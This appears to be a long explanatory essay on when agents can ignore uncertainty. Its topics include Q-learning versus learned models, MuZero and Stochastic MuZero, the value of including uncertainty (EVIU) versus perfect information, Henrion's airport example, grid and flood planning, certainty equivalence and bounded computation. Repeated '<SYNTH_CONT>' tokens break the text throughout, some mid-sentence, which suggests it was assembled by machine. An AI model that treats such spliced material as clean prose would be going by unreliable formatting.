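Rare disasters are even harder to learn. If the climber on the easy roof is carrying explosives, a fall has a utility of −49 and climbing is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−49) = 0.5. But an agent has an even chance of seeing 69 safe climbs in a row. If α is 1/n, the agent's stored value is exactly 1 until the first explosion, so until then the agent makes the same choice as one that keeps only the most likely outcome.

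### When the goals change

With only two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, the stored value of 0.6 happens to equal the probability of a safe climb. An agent that remembered the rewards could recover the probability and use it for a new goal. With a third outcome, the agent can no longer recover the probabilities from the stored value. Suppose the climber may also break a leg, which is worth 0.5 because the nearest doctor is a day away. Then a doctor moves in next door, which raises the value of a broken leg to 0.9.

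| | Roof A | Roof B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a safe landing | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a broken leg | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probability of death | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value of climbing, doctor far away | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of climbing, doctor next door | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Before the doctor arrives, the agent has the same stored values for both roofs, 0.6 for climbing and 0.9 for calling. This does no harm, because calling is best on both. After the doctor arrives, the agent should call on roof A and climb roof B, but the stored values are the same for both, so it can't tell which roof is which. The proof now applies to stored values as it did to the mode.

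An agent that had stored the probabilities could calculate the value of climbing directly, as 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The Q-learner has to climb roof B again to update its value. With α at 0.1, that value rises on average from 0.6 toward 0.92 and passes 0.9 after 27 climbs. If the agent always takes the action with the higher stored value, it will never make any of those climbs. Designers usually solve this by having the agent sometimes act at random. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it climbs in 5% of its decisions, so 27 climbs take about 540 decisions.

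Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, ran a test of this kind in a simulated corridor. Moves went the intended way 90% of the time, and the goal switched ends every 500 rounds. Each move gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 20. After the first switch, a Q-learner's average reward fell to about −7. A planner that had learned a model of the corridor recovered faster after every switch. It had to learn the reward's new location, but what it had learned about the effects of moves was still correct.

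So an agent with fixed goals and plenty of practice does not have to store probabilities, but they must affect the values it does store. The values of 0.6 and 0.99 for the two original roofs differ only because falls are more common on one of them. The agent represents uncertainty implicitly, because it can't recover the probabilities from these values. It needs an explicit representation, with alternatives and weights it can read and reuse, if its goals may change faster than it can relearn or if it can't get enough practice.

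A hidden state complicates storing values instead of probabilities, even when the goals are fixed. In the tiger problem, an agent could learn a value for opening each door based on how many more growls it has heard from the left than from the right. It would still have to track that difference, which is equivalent to its belief state.

### MuZero's single future

MuZero, a DeepMind program, combines stored values with planning. It works out the consequences of its actions in a model that it has learned, without anyone giving it the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three parts:

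1. A representation function turns what the program has observed, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a set of promising actions.

During training, the program compares its predictions over five steps with what happened in real play, and adjusts all three parts together. The hidden state only has to lead to the right rewards, values and choices of action, so it doesn't have to resemble the board. To pick a move, the program searches through possible sequences of actions in the model, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

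MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program, which did not plan.

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so each sequence of actions leads to exactly one hidden state. Unlike FF-Replan, which keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, MuZero gives that state a value averaged over the possible outcomes. If it learned about the dangerous roof, its hidden state for "climb" would have a value of about 0.6, the average over safe climbs and falls. That is as good as Q-learning for a single choice, but having only one hidden state is a problem when the agent observes a chance outcome and then chooses again.

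### The bear in the forest

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) shows this with a small example. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met, then chooses to hug it or run away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best policy in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which gives an average reward of 0.5, so the agent should stay at home.

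Suppose the agent has already learned to behave sensibly in the forest, and does the right thing 90% of the time. It now trains a model that predicts the reward for a sequence of actions and leaves out the bear. In its experience, 90% of hugs involved a teddy, so the model predicts

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

for "visit the forest, then hug". That beats 0.6, and the agent sets out for the forest. The prediction is accurate as a summary of past hugs. It is wrong as a forecast of what happens if the agent commits itself to hugging, because the bear influenced both the decision to hug and the reward. Rezende and colleagues compare this to a medical model that learns that leaving the hospital makes people healthier.

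| Way of valuing the forest | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average past reward from going there | 0.425 | Home |
| Past reward for "forest, then hug" | 0.85 | Forest |
| Hugging whichever bear appears | 0.25 | Home |
| Choosing after seeing the bear | 0.5 | Home |

Replacing 0.85 with 0.25 would fix the choice here, but 0.25 is too low, because no sensible agent hugs the grizzly. If staying at home had a value of 0.4, an agent using 0.25 would wrongly stay. Only a model with two futures, each with its own best action, gives the correct value, 0.5.

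But the model doesn't need a full description of the bear. Rezende and colleagues had the agent record which action it intended before any random experimenting, and trained the model to also predict that intention. A sensible agent intends to hug half the time and to run the other half. The planner treats these as two possible futures. Hugging gives a reward of 1 in one and running gives 0 in the other, so the average is 0.5. This also works for a foolish agent that always hugs grizzlies, since its intentions reveal the kind of bear just as well and the planner can do the opposite. It doesn't work if the agent has been acting at random, because its intentions then carry no information about the bear.

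The model without the bear misled the agent whenever an exhaustive search went three or more levels deep. MuZero's own style of search did "surprisingly well" on the same kind of problem, and Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees to find out why. The value MuZero stores for going to the forest is correct (0.425 in the example), and because it is low, the search explores less of what comes next. MuZero's learned policy also steers the search away from the forest if the agent doesn't usually go there. Finally, the correct value still has considerable weight when the search runs few simulations. That weight shrinks as the search continues, so a longer search can give worse results.

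These protections were not always enough. In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, the model that predicted a single future earned visibly less than the corrected model under both kinds of search.

Staying close to its learned policy protects MuZero from errors in its model in games without chance too. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of copies on three deterministic tasks. Like a table of stored values, the model suited the behavior that produced it, and its predictions got worse the more a plan differed from that behavior. The learned policy kept the search near plans for which the predictions were better, but this also limits how much MuZero can improve by planning.

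### Adding chance back

Stochastic MuZero, introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022), allows an action to have several possible outcomes by splitting each step in two. The action first leads to an afterstate, which is the situation after the agent has acted but before any chance event. The model then assigns a probability to each of several chance outcomes, and each outcome leads to a different next state.

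The puzzle game 2048 shows the division. The player slides all the numbered tiles in one direction, which merges equal neighbors. The game then adds a tile to a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. If the slide leaves five cells empty, that afterstate has ten possible successors, five with a new 2 (probability 0.18 each) and five with a new 4 (probability 0.02 each).

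During the search, the program chooses actions as MuZero does, but it samples chance outcomes from their predicted probabilities. In the forest, it would meet each bear in about half its simulations, pick an action for each bear, and value the trip at about 0.5.

The program has to learn what the chance outcomes are. During training, one part of it assigns one of a fixed set of codes to what happened next, and another part learns to predict the probability of each code before the outcome is known. Schrittwieser reports in a 2022 blog post that the program learned 21 outcomes for backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one for Go, which has no dice.

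The same method can help in games without dice if the agent can't predict its opponent. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li et al., 2021) treats the other chess player as part of the environment, so each reply becomes a chance outcome. Its model beat a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of recorded games. Antonoglou and colleagues note that a deterministic world can be so large and complex that it appears random to a finite agent. A bounded agent may therefore need to model chance outcomes even in a deterministic world.

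Stochastic MuZero clearly beat MuZero at 2048, with rounded average scores of 500,000 and 300,000 respectively in HyperAI's summary of the paper. In backgammon, according to Schrittwieser, it beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg with a much smaller search than the several million positions GNUbg searches on average. It also played Go as well as MuZero, so the added machinery for modeling chance did not weaken its play in a game without randomness.

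The advantage over MuZero is sometimes smaller. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of this family of programs, found that Stochastic MuZero only "marginally surpasses" MuZero in the benchmark's versions of 2048, and that Stochastic MuZero began to struggle as the number of chance outcomes rose from two to five.

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2022) reports an average score of 625,377 for a program that learns the values of positions by a relative of Q-learning, compared with about 510,000 for Stochastic MuZero. Guei's program also searches ahead, averaging over the possible new tiles using the game's actual odds, which Stochastic MuZero had to learn from play. It therefore uses explicit probabilities for the next few moves and stored values for more distant positions.

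Guei also combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, a variant that needs fewer simulations per move, and reduced the computation needed for training. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) applied a closely related method to another puzzle with random pieces.

### When an average is enough

Learning a distribution over next states can be impractical. If 100 numbers describe a state, the average next state also takes 100 numbers, but recording how every pair varies together takes 10,000, and every triple takes a million. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) examines when a planner can manage with the average alone.

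Let x be the list of features that describes a state, and suppose the value of a state is linear in them, meaning that it is a weighted sum, V(x) = w · x. Then the expected value of the next state x′ is

Σ P(x′) × V(x′) = Σ P(x′) × (w · x′)

= w · Σ P(x′) × x′ = w · E[x′].

The last expression contains only the average next state. Two distributions with the same average give the same answer, however different their spreads, and the agent loses nothing by forgetting which one it faced. (Some control problems have a related property called certainty equivalence.)

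Using the average next state fails when the value isn't linear in the state. Suppose a door opens only for someone with both a key and a code, and an action yields one or the other with equal probability but never both. If 1 means having an item and 0 means lacking it, the average next state has 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the code. If the value of a state is key × code, the average state has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true expected value is 0, because the door stays shut whichever item the action yields.

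Wan and colleagues point out that adding a third feature, for having both, fixes the problem. The new feature's average is 0, and the value is linear again because it depends only on this feature. An agent can always fix its features this way, but ten yes-or-no features have 1,023 combinations of one or more. Once the agent tracks the average of every combination, those averages specify the whole probability distribution.

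The average can also mislead an agent that will choose again after seeing the next state. Kudashkina and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. In one room, action A gives a reward of 0 and action B gives −5, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The agent can see which room it is in, so it can always get 0. But if it averages the two rooms before comparing actions, it values both actions at −2.5. It would then accept a reward of −1 to avoid the rooms, even though it could have got 0 by entering.

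As with the bear, the mistake comes from averaging too early. The agent should find the best action in each room and then average the values, but planning from an average room combines the rooms before the agent chooses an action. Kudashkina and colleagues therefore have the planner store a value for each room, assuming the best action there, instead of a value for each action. Both rooms are then worth 0, and so is their average. The researchers also advise against planning several steps ahead from an average state, because that state may be impossible, such as holding half a key.

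Averages of well-chosen features can serve more than one goal. On roof B, suppose the features are "safe landing", "broken leg" and "death". Their averages after a climb are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, which are also their probabilities. When the doctor moves in, the agent only has to change the weight on "broken leg" from 0.5 to 0.9. If it had instead stored a single feature for "survived", with an average of 1 on roof B, it could not work out how often the climb ends in a broken leg, whatever weight it chose.

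## Catching a flight and steering a system: what ignoring uncertainty costs

A mode-only agent loses 0.3 in expected utility on the dangerous roof and nothing on the easy one. In a 1982 dissertation, the decision analyst Max Henrion named this kind of loss the expected value of including uncertainty, or EVIU. Let x be the uncertain quantity and U(d, x) the utility of decision d. An agent that ignores uncertainty picks d_guess, the decision that would be best if x were exactly equal to its best guess. An agent that includes uncertainty picks d_full, the decision with the highest expected utility. Then

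EVIU = E[U(d_full, x)] − E[U(d_guess, x)]

where E stands for the average over the distribution of x. If that distribution is right, EVIU is never negative, because d_full has the highest average by definition.

The best guess in this formula is usually a median or mean rather than a mode. Henrion, in *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, fixes every uncertain quantity at its median. Operations researchers generally use the mean and call the difference the value of the stochastic solution, which *Modular and Mobile Capacity Planning for Hyperconnected Supply Chain Networks* (2026) traces to a paper by Birge, also from 1982. *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (2020) calls it the expected cost of ignoring uncertainty. The choice matters because the same problem can have a large EVIU when the guess is the mode and an EVIU of zero when it is the mean.

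EVIU is easy to confuse with the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, which is the value of information when the agent learns x exactly before choosing:

EVPI = E[max U(d, x)] − max E[U(d, x)]

On the dangerous roof, a person who knew in advance how the climb would end would climb 60% of the time and call the rest of the time, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Calling every time is worth 0.9, so EVPI is 0.06, a fifth of EVIU. On the easy roof, EVPI is 0.009 and EVIU is 0, so neither is an upper bound on the other.

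### When to leave for the airport

Henrion's best-known example is a traveler deciding how early to leave home for a flight. In a widely copied version, the drive has a median of 60 minutes and takes more than 78 minutes about one time in six. The walk from the parking garage has a median of 10 minutes, and the traveler must reach the gate between 20 and 40 minutes before departure, most likely 30. Leaving a minute earlier loses the traveler one minute, while missing the flight is as bad as losing 412 minutes on average.

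The medians add up to 100 minutes, so a traveler who treats them as certain leaves 100 minutes before the flight. The published expected loss for that choice is 313.7 minutes. With the full distributions, the best choice is to leave 140 minutes before the flight, for an expected loss of 151 minutes. The EVIU is the difference, 162.7 minutes.

The printed formula for travel time mistakenly adds the loss from missing the flight where it should add the gate time, which would make a typical trip nearly eight hours long. Recalculating with the gate time gives almost the same results as the published ones, and also shows how the loss depends on the type of guess.

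| Guess used for each stage | Minutes before departure | Chance of missing the flight | Expected cost | EVIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 95 | 63% | 354 | 202 |
| Median | 100 | 51% | 311 | 159 |
| Mean | 102 | 45% | 289 | 137 |
| Full distributions | 140 | 3% | 152 | |

A traveler who knew the exact travel time would leave just early enough to catch the flight, on average 102 minutes ahead. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore about 50 minutes, less than a third of the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) for the median, so a perfect traffic forecast would be worth less to this traveler than allowing for bad traffic.

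The gap is large because arriving a minute late wastes about seven hours, while arriving a minute early wastes only that minute. If the traveler allows 100 minutes, leaving one minute earlier lowers the chance of missing the flight by about 2.4 percentage points, which saves 0.024 × 412 ≈ 10 minutes on average. The traveler should allow more time until an extra minute saves only one minute on average, which happens at about 140 minutes.

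A traveler who relies on a best guess never makes this comparison, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect when they leave. If the penalty for missing the flight were ten times as large, this traveler would still leave 100 minutes ahead, with an expected loss of about 2,200 minutes. Leaving about 166 minutes ahead would reduce the expected loss to 177 minutes. Henrion's later version of the example uses different inputs but shows the same pattern. A traveler who plans with the medians leaves 80 minutes ahead and misses about half of all flights, while the full analysis gives a departure 110 minutes ahead.

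Engineers face the same kind of loss when they choose the capacity of a flood barrier. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) compares three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million and have average capacities of 10, 12 and 14. The highest load they will face averages about 8.1. Since even the cheapest system's average capacity exceeds that load, an engineer who ignores uncertainty buys it. But its expected damage is €5.31 million, compared with €0.84 million for the middle system. Adding the purchase price brings the expected totals to €18.31 million and €15.84 million, so the EVIU is €2.47 million. The EVPI is €2.3 million.

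For a loss that rises smoothly but faster on one side, Straub and colleagues use a function called LINEX. If demand is y and capacity is a, the loss is

exp(γ(y − a)) − γ(y − a) − 1,

where a larger γ makes a shortage worse relative to an excess. When y follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best capacity is the mean plus γσ²/2. Building for the mean instead gives

EVIU = exp(k) − 1 − k, with k = γ²σ²/2.

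With γ = 1, this is 0.15 when the standard deviation is 1, 4.4 when it is 2, and 84.5 when it is 3. The best guess is the same in all three cases, and an agent that relies on it has the same capacity in each.

### Estimates from planning studies

Most published estimates use a mean or median, but *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (Dong, Talkington and Xie, 2026) comes close to testing a planner that uses only the mode. The planner must expand power lines before knowing which of seven proposed data centers will go ahead. One of the paper's methods assumes that every project with a probability of at least 0.5 will go ahead and that the others won't. Because the model treats the projects as independent, this combination is the most likely one, or tied for it.

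The table gives averages, in millions of dollars per year, over 397 sets of probabilities on a synthetic 21-node network. The last column covers planners who used one set of probabilities when another was true.

| Plan | Investment | Expected total cost | Expected total cost, wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the likeliest combination | 16.5 | 219.7 | 446.6 |
| For all seven projects | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
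| For the full distribution | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.2 |

The EVIU is about $189 million a year for a planner who uses the most likely combination of projects, but only $12 million for one who assumes every project will go ahead. In one example, five projects have a probability of 0.8 and two have a probability of 0.1. A planner who uses the most likely combination prepares only for the five and spends $3.3 million. If one particular unlikely project then goes ahead, customers go without 121,198 megawatt-hours, a shortage the study values at $1.2 billion. A planner who uses the full distribution spends $18.5 million, which reduces that shortage to 5,555 megawatt-hours, valued at $56 million.

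The full-distribution plan minimizes expected cost, so it must have the lowest expected cost when the probabilities are right. A better test is how it does with wrong probabilities, and the full-distribution plan still beat the plan for all seven projects in 82% of those cases. But Dong and colleagues drew the true and assumed probabilities from the same range, so the test provides little evidence about a planner who is consistently too optimistic about every project. The plans ranked the same on a second test network, with average costs of $52 million for the full distribution, $81 million for all projects and $143 million for the most likely combination.

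Planning for the mean can be just as costly. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) compares two plans for spending a fixed budget on flood walls for Texas hospitals and nursing homes. One used the average flood depth at each site, and the other used all 27 storm scenarios. The reported differences and percentages imply the following expected flood losses, in millions of dollars, excluding the cost of the walls.

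| Budget | Plan for average depths | Plan for all storms | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 766 | 556 | 434 |
| 300 | 766 | 202 | 180 |
| 600 | 766 | 10 | 0 |

The plan for average depths does no better with $600 million than with $50 million. Suppose a hospital stays dry in 26 of 27 equally likely storms and is under nine feet of water in the other. Its average depth is four inches, so a planner who uses averages builds a very low wall and sees no reason to spend more. That wall does little in the storm that floods the hospital. The EVIU is larger than the entire budget in each row, so including uncertainty pays even if the plan that includes it spends the whole budget and the plan for average depths spends nothing.

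*Risk‐based environmental remediation* (Dakins, Toll and Small, 1994) estimated both quantities for a decision about how much contaminated sediment to remove from New Bedford Harbor, Massachusetts, so that flounder would meet a safety limit. Accounting for the existing uncertainty was worth about $20 million (EVIU), while then eliminating all of it would have added only about $16 million (EVPI).

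In *Choosing Fisheries Harvest Policies*, Frederick and Peterman (1995) simulated fish stocks whose size and growth the manager could only estimate. Adjusting the harvest for uncertainty usually added little to its expected value. The exception was a stock that overfishing could push below a threshold into irreversible collapse, a dead end like those that made FF-Replan fail.

### When the mean is enough

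In some problems the EVIU is exactly zero if the agent uses the mean. Suppose a system is at distance x from its target. The agent applies a correction u, then a random disturbance w arrives, and the cost is the square of the remaining distance. If w has mean m, the expected cost is

E[(x + u + w)²] = (x + u + m)² + Var(w).

The variance of w adds the same amount whatever the agent does, so the best correction is u = −x − m. An agent that knows only m makes the same choice as one that knows the whole distribution, a property called certainty equivalence.

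The mode doesn't have this property. Let w be 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The mean is 4, and correcting for it leaves an expected cost equal to the variance, which is 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 24. An agent that uses only the mode assumes w will be 0, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 10² = 40. The EVIU is 16, the square of the gap between mode and mean. The median is also 0, so an agent that uses it has the same EVIU.

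Certainty equivalence extends to a series of decisions if the system responds linearly and the costs are quadratic. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, which credits the result to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957, gives an example in which each period's deviation is 90% of the previous one plus the agent's correction and random noise. The cost each period is the squared deviation plus the squared correction, and each period counts 5% less than the one before. The best correction is about 52% of the current deviation, however noisy the system is. Noise adds about 28 to the total cost when its standard deviation is 1 and about 252 when it is 3, but no change in the agent's rule would reduce this added cost.

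*A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) limits the claim to the first period's action. An agent can choose that action as if every future disturbance will equal its mean. It can't fix later actions in advance this way, because it will have better forecasts by then and will have to solve the problem again using them.

The agent may still need to represent uncertainty when forecasting, because how far a new reading should move the mean depends on the evidence behind the old estimate. The same was true for the agent tracking how often its tools worked. A navigation system may therefore store a variance that it uses to estimate its position but not to decide how to steer.

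When the cost is the distance itself instead of its square, the mean can mislead the agent, but only to a limited extent. The course notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) prove that the agent's expected cost is at most three times the lowest possible. Let a₀ be the available action closest to the mean m, and let a be any other action. Going from a₀ to w by way of m and a can't be shorter than going directly, so

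|a₀ − w| ≤ |a₀ − m| + |m − a| + |a − w|.

The first distance on the right is no more than the second, because a₀ is the closest action to m. The second is no more than the average of the third, because the distance from a to an average of points is at most the average distance from a to those points. Averaging over w therefore gives at most three times the expected cost of a.

The notes include an example that comes close to this limit. The agent must choose −1 or +1, and w is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. The mean is 0, which is equally far from both actions. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing +1, its expected cost is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 98 = 2.96, compared with 1 for choosing −1. The mode, −1, leads to the right action. The limit doesn't apply to the airport, where the cost jumps when the traveler is late.

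### When the effect of the action is uncertain

Certainty equivalence also fails if the agent doesn't know how strongly its own action will work. The economist William Brainard analyzed this problem for economic policy. As Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found, the best policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. Suppose the cost is (x + bu)², where b is the unknown strength of the action, with mean 1 and variance v. The expected cost is

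E[(x + bu)²] = (x + u)² + v × u².

The variance now multiplies u², so a larger action makes the outcome more uncertain. The best action is u = −x / (1 + v), which is smaller in magnitude than the −x that an agent certain that b = 1 would choose.

Let x be 10, and let b be 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The action has either no effect or twice its expected effect. If the agent chooses −10, the system ends up at +10 or −10, and the cost is 100 either way, the same as for doing nothing. If the agent chooses −5, the system ends up at 10 or 0, for an average cost of 50.

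| Variance of b | Cost of choosing −10 | Best action | Cost of the best action | EVIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −9.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 25 | −8 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | −5 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | −2 | 80 | 320 |

When the variance is above 1, the agent that ignores uncertainty does worse than if it had done nothing.

Central bankers see this as a reason for caution. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites Alan Blinder's description of policymakers who work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes research on whether the same reasoning could justify slower or smoother changes in interest rates. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends Brainard's analysis to repeated decisions and finds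 that gradual adjustment is best.

Sometimes, though, an uncertain agent should do more. Suppose a disturbance w depends on the unknown strength b, so that w is −15 when b is 0 and +15 when b is 2. The means of w and b are still 0 and 1, so an agent that ignores uncertainty still chooses −10. When b is 0, the action has no effect and the cost is (10 − 15)² = 25. When b is 2, the cost is (10 + 15 + 2u)², which is zero at u = −12.5. The agent should therefore choose −12.5, a stronger action than −10, because its action has an effect only when a large correction is needed. Frederick and Peterman likewise advise fishery managers to calculate the adjustment for each stock instead of cutting every harvest by an arbitrary amount.

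### When ignoring uncertainty costs little

An agent can often tell that its EVIU is zero or small without calculating it. The table lists the main conditions under which this is true, and the guess that is good enough in each case.

| Condition | Guess that is enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One action is best for every possible value of x | Any possible value | No guess changes the choice |
| Each action's utility is linear in x | Mean | The average utility equals the utility of the average |
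| The cost is quadratic and the noise is simply added | Mean | The variance costs the same whatever the agent does |
| The distribution is symmetric with one peak, and the loss depends only on the size of the miss | Mode, median or mean | All three are at the center, which is the best place to aim |
| The uncertainty is small and utility changes smoothly | Mean | The choice is only slightly wrong, and utility is nearly flat around the best choice |
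| Mistakes are cheap to reverse | Often any reasonable guess | The agent's next action repairs most of the damage |

The first row doesn't cover a mean that can never occur, such as half a key.

As uncertainty shrinks, the loss from using the mean falls faster than the loss from using the mode. In Brainard's problem, the loss from using the mean of b (the EVIU) is x² × v² / (1 + v). Halving the standard deviation of b divides v by four, which cuts the loss to about a sixteenth when v is small. In the problem with the added disturbance, the loss from using the mode is the square of the gap between mode and mean. Halving the spread of w halves that gap, which cuts the loss only to a quarter.

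Very high stakes can also make a single guess good enough, if it is the right one. As Dong and colleagues raised the value of each megawatt-hour that customers go without, the plan based on the full distribution approached the plan that assumed all seven projects would go ahead. A planner who made that assumption then lost almost nothing by ignoring the probabilities, but it is the worst case and may be far from the most likely outcome.

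### Does EVIU depend on the scale of utility?

Utilities have no natural unit. If an agent multiplies all its utilities by 100, its preferences stay the same but its EVIU becomes 100 times as large. A critic could object that the number is therefore meaningless.

Changing the utility scale can change the EVIU, as the objection says, but it doesn't change the decisions that depend on it. A constant added to every utility cancels out in the subtraction, and multiplying every utility by a positive number can't make a zero EVIU positive. An agent deciding whether to include uncertainty has to compare the EVIU with the utility it would lose to the extra computing, and a change of unit multiplies both by the same number. The airport traveler should spend ten minutes on the analysis to save 159 minutes, whether the traveler counts in minutes or hours.

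Problems of different kinds can be compared using a ratio. Straub and colleagues divide the value of learning one quantity by the EVPI, and we can divide EVIU by EVPI in the same way. The result is 3.2 for the airport with medians and 1.25 for New Bedford Harbor. Because this ratio becomes very large when EVPI is near zero, EVIU / (EVIU + EVPI) is a more stable measure. It is the share of the gap between a best guess and perfect foresight that the agent can close without learning anything new. This share is 76% for the airport, 56% for the harbor and 83% for the dangerous roof.

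Perfect foresight may be an unrealistic standard, since nobody can learn the height of a future flood in advance. In Straub and colleagues' example, only €0.92 million of the €2.3 million expected value of perfect information (EVPI) comes from things research could discover, such as the barrier's true strength.

Changing the utilities relative to one another, however, changes what the agent wants. *Optimal power expansion planning under uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) estimates that an adaptive plan is worth $362 billion more than a deterministic one in Ethiopia and $80 billion more in Zimbabwe. Yet with no uncertainty in the model, building and running the Ethiopian system costs only about $13 billion. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding power shortages, so the estimate depends heavily on the price the planners put on shortages. The deterministic plan also follows a fixed schedule,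 so part of the difference comes from the adaptive plan's ability to change course.

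## Agents with little time or memory: one sample and a five-state memory

Including uncertainty can save a planner hundreds of millions of dollars, but if only one roof in a thousand is dangerous, a climber who always climbs loses just 0.0003 per roof by ignoring it. A bounded agent therefore needs a rule for when to bother. Let C be the utility the agent gives up to store a distribution and calculate with it, including what it loses through delay. The agent should ignore uncertainty if

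EVIU < C

where EVIU is the expected value of including uncertainty. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, counts knowing when to skip costly thinking as a part of rationality.

The same kind of comparison applies to any calculation. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe an agent that has to say whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 if it is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong, or it can pass and collect $1. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything below 2^40, which is about 1.1 trillion. Only about 3.75% of these numbers are prime, so an agent that always answers "not prime" earns an average of

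0.9625 × $1,000 − 0.0375 × $1,000 = $925

without looking at the number. A perfect calculation would earn $1,000, so it is worth at most $75. But if someone picks the numbers so that half of them are prime, the automatic answer earns nothing on average, and a perfect calculation is worth up to $999 more than passing.

To decide whether to calculate, the agent needs to know roughly how common primes are, how long its program will run, and how often the program is right. Halpern and colleagues include probabilities for the last two in their model. An agent that weighs up its own thinking therefore has more uncertainty to represent.

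### Deciding whether to think

This leads to a regress. To calculate the EVIU exactly, an agent must find the full distribution and the best decision under it, which is the work it hoped to avoid. A rough estimate takes less effort, but the agent could still ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; written in 1987) cuts off the regress by limiting how much effort a program spends choosing its method. Designers have to set this limit, which they can do by experiment or rule of thumb. They can also do much of the comparison between methods in advance.

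Horvitz's example is a program that monitors a patient in intensive care and must decide whether to give a costly treatment. It can run a long simulation, work through a simplified model that omits the less important connections between symptoms and diseases, or apply a stored rule. A physician has told the designers how quickly an answer loses value in different emergencies. The program multiplies the value of each method's answer by the fraction of that value that will remain when the answer arrives.

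The numbers here are invented but follow the pattern of Horvitz's curves. The simulation gives an answer worth 90 after ten minutes, the simplified model gives one worth 70 after three minutes, and the stored rule gives one worth 40 immediately.

| Value lost per minute of delay | Simulation | Simplified model | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (stable patient) | **73.5** | 65.9 | 40 |
| 10% (oxygen falling) | 31.4 | **51.0** | 40 |
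| 30% (blood pressure collapsing) | 2.5 | 24.0 | **40** |

The program only compares three numbers, which takes almost no time. It will choose badly if the physician misjudged how urgent the situation is, or if the simulation takes longer than it did in testing.

Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality avoids the regress inside the agent because it measures the performance of a whole program. A program that always answers "not prime" may be the best one for its machine even though it contains no estimate of what calculating is worth. Someone still has to find that program, but a designer can spread the effort over all its runs. If it takes an hour to find out whether uncertainty matters, and the answer saves one second per decision, the time saved makes up for the hour after 3,600 decisions. If the problem comes up only once, the hour can't be recovered, and the agent has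 to rely on a habit that worked on problems it takes to be similar.

### Deciding from one sample

Suppose a driver must choose the faster of two routes, a bridge and a tunnel. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) compares an ideal driver, who knows the probability that each route is faster, with one who imagines a few possible traffic conditions and takes the route that is faster in most of them. Each imagined case is a sample from the driver's beliefs about the traffic.

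Let p be the probability that the tunnel is faster. The ideal driver takes the likelier route. A driver who uses one sample takes the tunnel with probability p and the bridge with probability 1 − p, and so is right with probability

p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p).

When p is 0.7, that is 0.58, compared with 0.7 for the ideal driver. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the averages are 66.7% and 75%. For the majority of an odd number k of samples, the average works out at

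3/4 − 1 / (4(k + 2)),

which is 70% for three samples. Guessing at random is right 50% of the time, so the first sample provides two-thirds of everything the driver could gain from knowing p.

Samples also take time. Vul and colleagues suppose that the agent faces a long series of such choices and wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time. The table uses assumed times of 2 seconds to act and 0.2 seconds per sample. Vul and colleagues guess that this ten-to-one ratio fits a typical psychology experiment, but they call it speculation.

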